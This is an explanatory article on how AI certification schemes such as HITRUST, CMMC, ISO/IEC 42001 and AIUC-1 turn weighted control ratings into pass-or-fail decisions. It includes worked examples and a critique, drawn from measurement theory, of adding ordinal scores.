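# Aggregating weighted control scores into AI certification decisions

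## What is a weighted control score?

A weighted control score is a single number that sums up how well an AI system, or the organisation that provides it, meets the requirements of a certification scheme. An assessor rates the applicant on each requirement, multiplies each rating by a weight for the requirement's importance, and adds the results. An applicant whose total reaches the scheme's pass mark earns the certificate. The soundness of that decision depends on what the ratings and weights mean, and on whether strength on one requirement really makes up for weakness on another.

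A "control" here is a safeguard or practice that an assessor can check, such as logging or testing before release. Auditors use the word this way, and NIST, the US standards agency, has a similar glossary definition that includes any process, policy, device or practice that modifies risk. The research field called "AI control", which concerns models that might work against their developers, is a different subject.

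### Certification and its parties

Certification is part of conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that something fulfils stated requirements. The standard definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020). There, certification is a statement of conformity from a third party, meaning a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A provider that vouches for its own system issues a "declaration".

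The scheme owner writes the requirements and the rules for checking them. The assessor gathers evidence, decides, and issues the certificate to the applicant, usually the company that provides the AI system. The buyer relies on the certificate and may never see the findings behind it. These roles can overlap, since ISO (2025), in a draft revision of its guidelines for such schemes, allows the scheme owner to be a regulator, a trade association or the assessor itself. Under ISO's definition, the certificate does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, though the word "certified" may suggest one.

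AI certification is a young business. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market for AI assurance, the wider trade of measuring and vouching for AI systems, at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. Independent third parties were a fairly small part of that market. International guidance on building certification schemes for AI is still in draft. The German standards body DIN lists the draft, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), as an August 2026 edition with a public comment period that ran until 3 November.

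A scheme owner must first decide what to certify. An early working draft of the same guidance, ISO's *Information technology* (2024), listed 25 properties of AI systems that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, privacy, controllability and truthfulness. The draft added that a scheme can use a property only if it can be restated as a requirement that an assessor can check. There was less agreement on whether to certify the AI system itself, the provider's management system (its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI), or both. Some commenters objected to any reliance on management systems, because under them the provider sets its own objectives and may aim too low. This matters for scoring because a list can include controls of both kinds, which adds safeguards the assessor has tested to policies the assessor has only read.

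### From requirement to verdict

An assessment starts with the scheme's requirements, each of which is a written demand that a control exist and work. The security certifier HITRUST, for instance, has up to 44 requirements specific to AI security, according to its *Key aspects of this assessment and certification at a glance*. The assessor collects evidence for each requirement by testing, inspection or audit.

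The assessor then turns the evidence into a rating of how well the applicant meets that requirement. The rating may be a plain met or unmet, or a word to which the scale's designers have assigned a number. These numbers vary considerably between scales. RAII's *RAI Certification* (2022), a draft scheme from May 2022, gave 0 points for "needs improvement", 1 for "satisfactory", 3 for "good" and 5 for "excellent", so satisfactory work on a five-point question earned a fifth of the points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI developers' safety policies, gives 10% for a criterion that the developer barely acknowledges, 50% for moderate treatment and 75% for good treatment with substantial detail.

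Next come the weights. Write $r_i$ for the rating on requirement $i$, as a share of the best possible rating (so between 0 and 1), and $w_i$ for its weight. The weighted total is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the applicant passes if $T$ is at least the pass mark. Only the ratios between weights count: weights of 50, 30 and 10 give the same totals as 5, 3 and 1. The formula is common well beyond certification. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, scores each test task with it, multiplied by 100. The protocol then takes a plain average over seven suites of tasks, so that suites with 22 tasks do not swamp the small ones. Counting every task once would have been a weighting too, just not one that anybody had thought about.

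A certification scheme uses the total score to turn what assessors find, which is a matter of degree, into a yes-or-no decision. In ISO's vocabulary, an audit establishes the *extent* to which the applicant fulfils the requirements, and the decision is the conclusion that the applicant has or has not demonstrated fulfilment. ISO's 2025 draft calls this decision the defining activity of conformity assessment, and adds that a scheme owner picks requirements whose fulfilment would resolve the need for assurance. An applicant that passes with 85% has not fulfilled all of them, so the buyer's assurance also depends on the scheme owner's judgement that the pass mark, say 80%, is high enough.

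### Scales and decision rules

Much of the argument over such totals is about what kind of numbers go into them. The numbers on an *ordinal scale* show only order, so the gaps between them carry no meaning. The classic example in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is the hardness scale for minerals, which ranks one mineral above another without showing how much harder it is. On an *interval scale*, the differences between numbers can be compared. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, although 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The ratings "critical", "high" and "low" are clearly in order, but a scheme that turns them into 5, 3 and 1 and adds them up also treats the gaps between them as meaningful.

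Schemes also differ in how they turn ratings into a verdict. A *compensatory rule*, usually a weighted total with a pass mark, lets good ratings make up for bad ones. A *conjunctive rule* requires the applicant to meet every requirement. A *veto* is a condition that an applicant must meet to be certified, whatever the total.

Compensation is inherent in adding scores, so careful drafting cannot remove it. Analysts who use weighted totals to choose between policies or projects know this well. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) warns about it and suggests absolute minimums on each criterion as a partial remedy. Two recent proposals for assessing AI systems limit compensation in different ways. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives each stage of the system's life cycle one of four ratings and uses the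 weakest stage's rating as the overall rating, so excellent work at one stage cannot make up for poor work at another. The test procedure in *AI Assurance* (2026) keeps a weighted score with a pass mark of 0.8 but also requires full marks for safety compliance and for factual correctness, however high the system's score.

### Eighteen controls and two applicants

A small invented scheme makes the compensatory rule easier to examine. It has 18 controls in three classes of importance, and each control is either met or unmet. The pass mark is 80%, or 32 of the 40 points.

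| Class | Controls | Weight of each | Points in the class | Cost of one gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 5 | 15 | 12.5 percentage points |
| High | 5 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 percentage points |
| Low | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.5 percentage points |

Applicant A misses one critical control and meets the other seventeen. It scores 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, and passes. Applicant B meets all the critical and high controls but misses nine of the ten low ones. It scores 31 out of 40, or 77.5%, and fails.

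The scheme lets every applicant lose up to eight points, on any controls, and still pass. A could miss a high control as well as the critical one and still pass, at exactly 80%, but it would fail if it missed a second critical control. B would reach 32 points and be certified if it fixed any one of its nine gaps. The weights and the pass mark together allow an applicant to pass without one critical and one high control, though the scheme owner may never have decided to allow this, or even considered it.

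If the critical control that A lacks is testing before release, many buyers would be surprised to learn that A holds the certificate and B does not. Their surprise alone does little to prove the decision wrong, because B's nine gaps might point to a provider that neglects everything it thinks it can get away with, and A's remaining safeguards might catch whatever the missing tests would have found. The formula can't account for either possibility because its only inputs are eighteen ratings and three weights.

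### Three uses of a total

People use weighted totals for different jobs, and a total that is good enough for one of them may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of a weighted control score is tracking one's own progress. Suppose a provider scores itself against the same controls in January and June. If no rating has fallen and at least one has risen, the total goes up under any set of positive weights, so errors in the weights cannot turn an improvement into a decline. Such errors matter only when some ratings rise and others fall, and even then the provider can check the full list of ratings to see what changed. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), an official UK blog post by RTAU on certification in other sectors, mentions this kind of use, in which auditors can share results with the organisation they audited to show where it could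 improve.

Ranking applicants against each other requires more, because A and B have different gaps and cannot be compared without some rate of exchange between a critical control and a low one. The weights set that rate, so if they are wrong, the order may be wrong too. The level of the totals does not matter, since the ranking would stay the same if every applicant scored ten points too high. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, scores developers' policies on weighted criteria so that readers can compare them, and no certificate depends on the result. British policy on public spending is cautious even about ranking. The Government Analysis Function notes that officials may use multi-criteria scoring to appraise a long list of options but must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

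A pass/fail decision is the most demanding use of a weighted score. The rates of exchange must hold, as in ranking, and 80% must also mean "enough" for every combination of gaps that adds up to it. Small errors also do more harm. A one-point error may swap two neighbours in a ranking, but in the example it would give B a certificate. Examiners have dealt with this problem for longer than AI certifiers have. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) argue that an examiner must check the reliability of the verdict separately from that of the points. They studied 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass three components, each with a reliability above 0.75. The estimated agreement between the overall verdict and the students' true competence, corrected for chance, was only 0.49, where 1 would be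 perfect. This figure does not carry over to a weighted total, because the rule was conjunctive and very few students failed, both of which tend to lower it. The study does show that fairly reliable scores can produce a much less reliable verdict.

The verdicts on A and B are right only if A's seventeen controls make up for the critical one it lacks, well enough that a buyer can do without it, and B's nine low gaps together leave a buyer worse off than A's single gap does. For the scheme to get both cases right by more than luck, five low gaps must also be as bad as one critical gap, whichever five they are and whatever else the applicant has or lacks. The line between acceptable and unacceptable must also fall at 32 points, so that B, which is one low control short of it, deserves to be refused.

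## How do certification schemes turn findings into a pass or a fail?

HITRUST's AI security certificate works much like the invented scheme, with an average and a pass mark. It covers the security of a provider's deployed AI system, and HITRUST warns that holders must still deal with other risks, such as those to privacy and transparency. The certificate comes in two grades. The ai1 is an add-on to HITRUST's one-year general security certificates, the e1 and i1, and the ai2 is an add-on to its two-year certificate, the r2.

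An applicant for HITRUST's ai1 certification needs an average of at least 83 out of 100 over its AI security requirements, and an applicant for the ai2 needs at least 62. HITRUST set these marks in *HAA 2024-008* (2024), its original advisory on the certificate, and kept them in version 1.2 of its *Assessment Handbook*, which *HAA 2026-001* (2026) brought into force for assessments submitted from 15 April 2026. Del Giudice and Pistiner (2026), who work for a firm that carries out these assessments, reported in July in *Crowe Quarterly Update on HITRUST* that HITRUST was planning to change how certificate holders share their reports, but not how it scores them.

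### From evidence to a rating

Each requirement has one or more elements. The assessor checks how many of them the applicant has put in place and on what share of its systems and sites. The scoring rubric from HITRUST (2023) has five ratings. Coverage of up to 10% earns no points, 11 to 32% earns a quarter of the points, 33 to 65% half, 66 to 89% three quarters, and 90% or more full points.

These bands are wide. A provider that runs a control on a third of its systems gets half the points, and a control that is missing from one system in ten can still count as fully compliant. But the steps between HITRUST's ratings are equal, and each step down loses 25% of the points. In the RAII draft, an applicant rated "good" instead of "excellent" lost 40% of the points for that question.

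If a control works at some sites and not at others, the assessor can rate the sites separately and take the average. In the rubric's example, a company has two data centres, one rated at 75% and the other at zero. The average of 37.5% falls in the middle band, so the company gets 50%.

The applicant may propose weights for its sites, as long as it gives a reason that HITRUST accepts. In the handbook's example, ten of a company's twelve applications run in one data centre and two in the other. If a control works only in the larger centre, equal weights give it 50% coverage, which earns half the points. Weighting by applications raises the coverage to 83%, which earns three quarters of the points. Some of the weighting therefore happens within the ratings, before the total is calculated.

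A control that has had no occasion to operate in the past year can also earn full points for implementation, but the assessor must first confirm from records that no occasion arose. HITRUST is stricter about new controls, which must have been running for 90 days before the assessor may test them. Shorter periods earn no partial credit.

### Seven missing controls out of 44

An ai1 assessment scores only whether the applicant has implemented each requirement, and every requirement counts equally. According to HITRUST (2024), the applicant's answers to three questions about its system determine how many of the 44 AI requirements apply. If all 44 apply, each is worth about 2.3 points of the average. An applicant can then score zero on seven requirements and pass with 84.1 if the other 37 are perfect, but with eight zeros it scores 81.8 and fails. If only 30 requirements apply, it can score zero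 on five and still pass if the rest are perfect.

HITRUST considered 13 threats to AI systems, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads. The average does not depend on which of these threats the missing controls address. Seven missing controls give an average of 84.1 whether they all defend against one threat or are spread over several.

An applicant that is fully compliant on 15 requirements and "mostly compliant" on the other 29 would average 83.5, almost the same score as the applicant with seven zeros. A buyer who knows only that both passed cannot tell which provider has every control at least mostly in place and which has no working version of seven of them.

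For an ai1, but not an ai2, HITRUST also lets the applicant exclude, or "carve out," a service provider from the assessment. Requirements that are entirely the service provider's responsibility then become "not applicable" and don't count toward the average. This matters for AI because many providers build on a model that another company runs. The applicant must document the exclusion and still answer for any part of a requirement that it carries out itself.

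### Documents without implementation

The ai2 assessment looks at more than implementation. It can score each requirement on five "maturity levels", with these weights:

| Level | What the assessor looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that requires the control | 15 |
| Procedure | Instructions for carrying it out | 20 |
| Implemented | The control at work in the systems assessed | 40 |
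| Measured | Monitoring of whether it works | 10 |
| Managed | Action on what the monitoring finds | 15 |

HITRUST (2019) adopted these weights because it believed they better reflect what each level adds to how an organisation manages risk. Implementation now counts twice as much as any other level. HITRUST presented this as a matter of priorities and included no calculation for the numbers in its announcement.

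The last two levels are optional. An applicant that leaves them out can score at most 75 on each requirement, so the pass mark of 62 is 82.7% of the points it can get. For such an applicant, ai1 and ai2 are about equally strict, although a pass mark of 62 looks far more lenient than one of 83.

A provider gets 35 points on a requirement for writing a full policy and procedure, even if it has never put the control into operation. It can do this on 14 of the 44 AI requirements, almost a third, and still pass with 62.3 if it scores 75 on the other 30. With 15 such requirements, it scores 61.4 and fails.

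If the applicant chooses to have all five levels scored, the limit is higher still. With perfect scores of 100 on 19 requirements, it could leave the other 25 documented but not implemented and pass with 63.1. Few applicants are likely to have scores like these, since a company that measures and manages 19 controls perfectly would probably have implemented more of the rest. But the optional levels can still change the decision, because they give an applicant up to 25 extra points on each of its best controls, which can offset controls it has not implemented.

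An applicant can also pass with gaps in every requirement. If its documents are perfect but it runs each control on only two thirds of its systems, it gets 15, 20 and 30 points for the first three levels, and the total of 65 is enough to pass.

### Plans and floors

In addition to its rules on averages, HITRUST requires a corrective action plan for some gaps, in which the applicant describes how it will fix the problem, names a person responsible and sets a date. HITRUST also applies the rules of the underlying certificate to the AI requirements. Its latest handbook has new flowcharts for them, which HITRUST describes as a fuller picture of the existing process, not a change to it.

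HITRUST groups requirements under headings called control references. For an e1 or i1, a requirement that is less than fully compliant needs a plan if the average score for its control reference is below 80. If the AI requirements in an ai1 work the same way, a requirement that scores zero needs a plan unless its control reference contains at least four perfect scores. Most of the seven requirements that scored zero would probably need a plan.

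An r2 assessment requires a plan when a requirement scores below 71, its implementation is incomplete, its control reference averages below 71, and r2 certification requires that control reference. A control that exists only on paper scores 35. If the other controls in its control reference each score 75, it avoids a plan only in a group of ten or more, so nearly all of the 14 paper controls would need plans. If the others each score 100, two of them are enough to raise the group's average to 78.3, and HITRUST then records a "gap" that does not require a plan.

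An applicant can earn HITRUST's r2 certification before it completes its plans to fix problems. HITRUST's online handbook includes an example of such an applicant, and some of its model plans have the status "Not Started". Under the handbook's rules, the assessor reviews each plan for specificity, clarity, spelling and grammar, and also considers whether the applicant can show progress. For a requirement that scores 62 or more, the applicant may accept the risk instead of fixing the problem if it documents an analysis of that risk.

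The next check on an ai2 holder comes after a year. By then, HITRUST normally expects work to have begun on at least half of the required plans. Draft documents and minutes of meetings about the repair can count as progress, but a project plan does not. A provider with 14 paper controls could therefore keep its certificate with seven repairs under way and seven not begun. HITRUST can still suspend or revoke the certificate if it thinks progress is too slow given the number and complexity of the plans. An ai1 certificate expires after one year, and the holder must have every AI requirement assessed again to get a new one.

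HITRUST also sets minimum scores, but for domains, which are groups of requirements on one subject, such as access control or incident management. An applicant must reach the pass mark in every domain to earn the underlying certificate, and it can't get the AI certificate without it. HITRUST explains that assurance about an AI system is unreliable without assurance about the ordinary IT it runs on.

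These floors add some protection for the ai2. The AI requirements count towards the r2's domain averages, so gaps concentrated in one domain can fail the whole application. If four of a domain's ten requirements are AI controls that exist only on paper, and the other six score 75, the domain averages 59 and the applicant loses both certificates. The floors don't protect an ai1 in this way, because the e1 and i1 averages leave out the AI requirements. All seven zeros could be in the same domain without affecting the underlying certificate.

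The criteria for both grades set no minimum score for any single requirement. HITRUST states openly in its handbook that an applicant can be certified with a small number of control gaps if it has met other, corresponding requirements.

The handbook has stricter rules for substitutes. An applicant that cannot implement a requirement may ask HITRUST to approve a different control in its place. The applicant must submit a risk analysis showing that the substitute addresses a similar type and level of risk, and a committee decides. The substitute cannot be a control that is already required elsewhere. HITRUST's reason is that an applicant must implement all the requirements to reach a "minimally acceptable level of residual risk".

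That reason is hard to reconcile with the pass mark. The committee would turn down an applicant that offered its good access control as a substitute for a missing AI control, since access control is already on the list. Under the average, the same applicant gets credit for the same access control without having to provide a risk analysis. The pass mark could be defended as a tolerance for ordinary imperfection, with the requirements as a target, but seven absent controls seem a generous tolerance, and HITRUST would need to explain why they leave an acceptable risk when its own handbook suggests that they do not.

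The buyer may not learn about the gaps and plans. The full report lists them, but HITRUST also issues a separate copy of the certification letter so that holders can share only what they think necessary. A buyer who wants to know which controls are missing should ask for the full report.

### The Defense Department's deductions

The US Defense Department also scores its contractors, but it uses a very different rule to turn the score into a decision. Its *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) covers 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' networks. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met. It loses five if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the information, three if the effect is more confined, and one if the effect is limited or indirect.

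These are ordinal judgements turned into numbers, as in the invented scheme. Each requirement is scored as met or unmet, except multi-factor login and encryption, which can earn partial credit. Because the deductions add up to 313, a contractor's score can fall as low as minus 203.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) uses this score to decide which contractors may handle the information. At Level 2, a contractor must eventually meet all 110 requirements. If it scores at least 88, which is 80% of 110, it can get a conditional certificate with some requirements unmet, but it must close the remaining gaps within 180 days.

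That 80% is much stricter than the 80% in the invented scheme. A contractor can lose at most 22 of a possible 313 points, so the pass mark is about 93% of all the weighted points.

The CMMC rule of 2024 also limits which requirements a contractor may defer. A contractor cannot defer any five-point requirement, or any three-point requirement except where it encrypts the information with a product that lacks the required federal validation. Some one-point requirements, including escorting visitors, must also be in place from the start. A contractor cannot complete the assessment without a system security plan, which describes its network and how it protects that network.

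These limits matter more than the weights. A contractor that misses a single five-point requirement scores 105, or 95%, and gets no certificate, not even a conditional one. If the score alone decided, it could miss four such requirements and pass with 90, because even the heaviest weight is small compared with the total. The department thus uses the total only to limit how many lesser repairs a contractor may have outstanding at once. Those repairs also have a deadline, so good scores elsewhere can give a contractor more time to fix a gap but never excuse it permanently.

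Under this rule, Applicant A from the invented scheme would be refused because it lacks a critical control. Applicant B would have a better case because its nine gaps are all of a kind that can usually wait, but nine might still be too many.

None of the 110 requirements is specific to AI. They protect the network of a company that builds AI for the military, and the score does not show whether the company's model resists attack. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, building on existing frameworks such as CMMC. If the department also extends the scoring to AI, it will have to decide which AI controls should be worth five points and, more importantly, which ones a contractor may not defer.

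### Deciding without a total

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, does not use a total score. The standard covers how an organisation governs its AI and lists 38 controls in an annex. The organisation decides which it needs and must justify leaving any out. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the bodies that audit against the standard. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which contains the basic decision rule.

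Under that rule, an auditor who finds an unmet requirement calls it a major nonconformity if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one if it does not. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the applicant has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, it only has to accept the applicant's plan to correct them.

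Applicant A would probably have to wait for its certificate, since an auditor could hardly treat missing pre-release tests as minor if the organisation relies on them to keep its AI safe. Applicant B could be certified at once with nine plans. These verdicts are the opposite of the invented scheme's, and they use no weights or pass mark.

B is still not guaranteed a certificate, because under ISO/IEC 17021-1 several minor nonconformities linked to the same requirement or issue can show a systemic failure and so amount to a major one. An auditor could treat B's nine gaps as a major nonconformity if they all arose because nobody was assigned responsibility for the controls, but they would remain minor if they were unrelated oversights.

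The drawback of grading gaps as major or minor is that the result depends much more on the auditor. Two auditors may disagree about whether a gap is major, and that one judgement can decide the outcome, while a disagreement over one rating in an average of 44 usually changes little. An auditor who wants to keep a client also has a reason to call a gap minor. Assessors in a points scheme can be generous too, but a weak applicant would need more than one generous rating to pass.

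AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), leaves less room for such trade-offs. Its requirements are either mandatory or optional, and an applicant must meet every mandatory one that applies to it. Because this rule is conjunctive, the important choices are about which requirements to make mandatory. A good applicant can be blocked by a trivial requirement if it is mandatory, and careful assessment can't make up for leaving a vital requirement off the mandatory list.

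AIUC-1 also has more frequent checks than HITRUST's standard. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, an established type of audit of a service company's controls. The offering includes quarterly technical tests of the AI agent.

### Who makes the judgement?

All these rules depend on whoever supplies the findings. Developers of the most capable AI systems have recently promised to bring in outside assessors, without settling who they should be. According to Desai, under a White House accord of 29 September 2026, AI companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. An independent board committee is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

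Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could then meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks.

Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments, and so stands to gain from stricter rules about who may do them. The argument is still good, and it applies to scores too. Under HITRUST's rules, an assessor makes many decisions before adding up any scores, including which requirements apply and whether a control covers 65% or 66% of the systems. HITRUST tries to check these decisions by having its own staff repeat a sample of each assessor's work, including some of the AI requirements. Without such checks,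 an average of 83 would be much less reliable.

### How common is pure addition?

None of the five certificates in the table depends only on adding up scores. The ai1 comes closest, since an applicant needs only a high enough average to pass its AI requirements. The two organisations that calculate a total also apply other rules, and the Defense Department, which weights requirements by importance, does not let a contractor make up for missing an important one by meeting others. Five examples are too few to show how common each kind of rule is across the market.

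| Scheme | Scale | Weights | Rule for passing | Vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST ai1 | Five ratings, from 0 to 100% | All requirements equal | AI average of at least 83 | Failure to earn the e1 or i1; no veto for a single AI requirement |
| HITRUST ai2 | Five ratings on three to five maturity levels | 15, 20, 40, 10 and 15 for the levels; all requirements equal | AI average of at least 62 | Failure to earn the r2, including a score below 62 in any domain; no veto for a single AI requirement |
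| CMMC Level 2 | Met or unmet, with two exceptions | 5, 3 or 1 | All requirements met; conditional pass at 88 of 110 points | Any five-point gap, nearly all three-point gaps and some one-point gaps |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Conformity, minor or major nonconformity | None | Major nonconformities corrected; plans accepted for minor ones | Any uncorrected major nonconformity |
| AIUC-1 | Met or unmet | None | All applicable mandatory requirements met | Any unmet mandatory requirement |

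## Can ordinal ratings and weights be added?

The Defense Department deducts 5, 3 or 1 points for a gap, depending on how serious it is, but its definitions don't establish that the worst kind of gap is five times as bad as the mildest. Deductions of 16, 4 and 1 would fit the definitions equally well.

The debate over how such numbers may be used began in psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation, and seven years later its members still disagreed. They had used a loudness scale by the psychologist Stevens as a test case. Stevens replied in 1946 that they disagreed mainly about the word "measurement". He defined it broadly, as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted the results into four kinds of scale.

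| Scale | What the numbers record | Permitted recoding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap | Football shirt numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Size of differences | Multiply by a positive constant, then add a constant | Celsius |
| Ratio | Ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Length |

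Stevens judged a statistic by whether it still holds after a permitted recoding, which changes the numbers but keeps everything the scale records. Any recoding of an ordinal scale that keeps the order leaves the same item at the median, but an item at the mean may not stay at the mean.

Measurement theory, which Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, describe as the study of how numbers can reflect relationships among things, later extended this test from statistics to conclusions. A conclusion is *meaningful*, in the technical sense, if no permitted recoding can change whether it is true. For a conclusion $K$ about ordinal numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this means that

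$$K(x_1, \dots, x_n) \iff K(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

for every strictly increasing function $f$. A conclusion that fails the test can still happen to be correct, but the numbers give no reason to believe it, since an equally good set of numbers would support the opposite.

### Four sets of weights, four pairs of verdicts

In the invented scheme with 18 controls, each control is either met or unmet, so the spacing of the ratings is not a problem. The spacing of the weights can be a problem, because if "critical", "high" and "low" express only an order, the scheme owner may replace 5, 3 and 1 with any three positive numbers in the same order.

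| Weights (critical, high, low) | Applicant A (one critical gap) | Applicant B (nine low gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 35/40 = 87.5%, pass | 31/40 = 77.5%, fail |
| 9, 4, 1 | 48/57 = 84.2%, pass | 48/57 = 84.2%, pass |
| 18, 3, 2 | 71/89 = 79.8%, fail | 71/89 = 79.8%, fail |
| 16, 4, 1 | 62/78 = 79.5%, fail | 69/78 = 88.5%, pass |

All four combinations of verdicts are possible without either applicant changing a control. A scheme owner who can defend only the order of the classes therefore has no grounds for certifying A and refusing B, or the reverse. An owner who means that one critical control is worth five low ones is using weights that are more than ordinal, and must show where the ratio came from.

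Ratings with more than two levels raise the same problem. The provider with 15 fully compliant and 29 "mostly compliant" requirements averages 83.5 under HITRUST's rules and passes the ai1. If "mostly compliant" were worth 70 points instead of 75, that provider would average 80.2 and fail, while the provider with seven missing controls would still pass with 84.1.

HITRUST can reasonably defend the spacing of its ratings as a measure of coverage. It scores "mostly compliant" as 75, which is near the middle of the 66 to 89% coverage band for that rating. It is less clear whether protection grows in proportion to coverage, since an attacker may need only one system on which the control is missing.

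### What the order alone can settle

If an applicant meets every control that another meets, and at least one more, it has the higher total however the weights are recoded, as long as they stay positive. But this rarely helps, because only about 1.1% of all possible pairs of different results on 18 controls are related in this way.

Using the order of the classes lets us rank more pairs of applicants, provided that controls in the same class count equally. One applicant then ranks above another under every permitted set of weights if it has no more critical gaps, no more critical and high gaps together, and no more gaps overall, with fewer on at least one of these counts. This rule ranks about 62% of the pairs of the 264 possible combinations of gap counts. It can't rank A and B, because A has more critical gaps and B has more gaps overall.

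Whether an applicant passes is harder to settle, but three extreme cases show which verdicts hold whatever the weights are. If all the weights are nearly equal, an applicant can miss up to 20% of the 18 controls, or three, and still pass. If low controls have almost no weight and the other two classes are nearly equal, it can miss one of the eight critical and high controls. If critical controls have almost all the weight, it can't miss any of the three. Every other permitted set of weights is a mixture of these cases, so an applicant passes under all of them only if it has no critical gap, at most one high gap and at most three gaps in total.

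Seven combinations of gaps meet that standard. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the scheme certifies 23. The other 16, including Applicant A's single critical gap, pass because of the particular weights the scheme owner chose. Another 180 combinations fail under any permitted weights, so the order of the classes is much better for identifying bad applicants than good ones.

A statistic can pass the test of meaningfulness and still not be useful. The median, for example, is permitted for ordinal ratings, but an applicant that missed all eight critical and high controls and met the ten low ones would have a median rating of "met".

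### The case for adding anyway

Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data. He conceded that most of the scales psychologists used effectively were ordinal, and that "illegal" statistics on them often led to fruitful results. The error in such an average depends on how unequal the steps between ratings are.

Frederic Lord went further in a 1953 satire, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the freshmen complain that theirs are too low. The professor protests that averaging football numbers isn't allowed, but a statistician averages them anyway and finds that a fair draw would hardly ever produce a mean that low. The statistician argues that the calculation works the same way wherever the numbers came from.

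The statistician is right about how the machine hands out numbers, but their average would not show which team plays better. HITRUST could similarly use scores to find assessors who award unusually many points, even if the points measured nothing. A certificate is different, because the buyer wants to know about the provider's safeguards.

Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argued against the idea that data have a fixed scale type. In their example, guests at a reception received numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest checked whether her number matched, which is a nominal use, and then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats the winning number as a count. A guest with ticket 56 realised that he had arrived too early to win, which is an ordinal use. The scale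 type depended on the question and on what else the guests knew.

This is a good objection to any rule that forbids arithmetic just because a number began as a rank. It is less useful to a scheme owner who knows only the order of the classes. The guest could treat 126 as a count because she knew that the tickets started at 1 and went to each person who came in. A scheme owner needs similar knowledge of what a weight of 5 stands for.

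The most practical defence is that totals of many ordinal items are often similar however one codes the items. Even in the invented scheme, if each applicant has a 15% chance of missing each control, independently of the others, totals with weights of 5, 3 and 1 have a correlation of 0.93 with totals that use 16, 4 and 1. A researcher testing whether large providers score better than small ones would probably reach the same answer with either set of weights.

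The verdicts agree much less well than the totals. In the same imaginary population, 74% of applicants pass with the first set of weights and 61% with the second, and 19% get a different verdict. Most of those whose verdict changes have one critical gap and few others, like A. A correlation describes the whole range of totals, but a verdict depends only on whether a total reaches the pass mark, and many of these applicants score close to it. The defence is strongest when there are many items, no item carries much weight, applicants rated well on one item tend to be rated well on others, and the user cares about averages. It is weak when a few controls carry large weights and many applicants score near the pass mark.

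Some psychologists want a stronger basis for adding ratings. In *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, Wright argues that quantitative thinking is almost impossible without linear measures, and recommends the methods of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. In Rasch's model, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between their ability and the question's difficulty. If the data fit the model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that the test can provide, and an analyst can convert it to an interval scale.

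A certifier could test whether its controls fit this model, but it would have to give up unequal weights. The model also assumes that all the items reflect a single quality. That is plausible for the questions in an arithmetic test, which are much alike, but less so for controls. Logging and testing before release do different jobs, so a provider that does only one lacks what the other provides, however careful it is.

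### The risk priority number

Engineers had a similar problem with failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Traditionally, the team multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and dealt with the failures with the highest numbers first. Krisper (2021) objects in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplication is undefined for such ratings.

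Multiplying ratings requires more than equal steps, because the result also depends on where the scale starts. A failure rated 10, 2 and 2 has a priority number of 40 and ranks above one rated 3, 3 and 4, which has 36. If the engineers numbered the same ten levels from 0 to 9, the products would be 9 and 12, and the second failure would rank first. Adding the ratings would give the same ranking on both scales, since every failure would lose three points.

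Krisper also criticises the content of the scales. The severity scale combines four kinds of effect, from annoyance to safety failure, in one ranking. A better detection rating can also cut the priority number sharply without making the hazard less severe. If a failure is rated 10 for severity and 5 for occurrence, improving detection from 10 to 2 lowers its priority number from 500 to 100.

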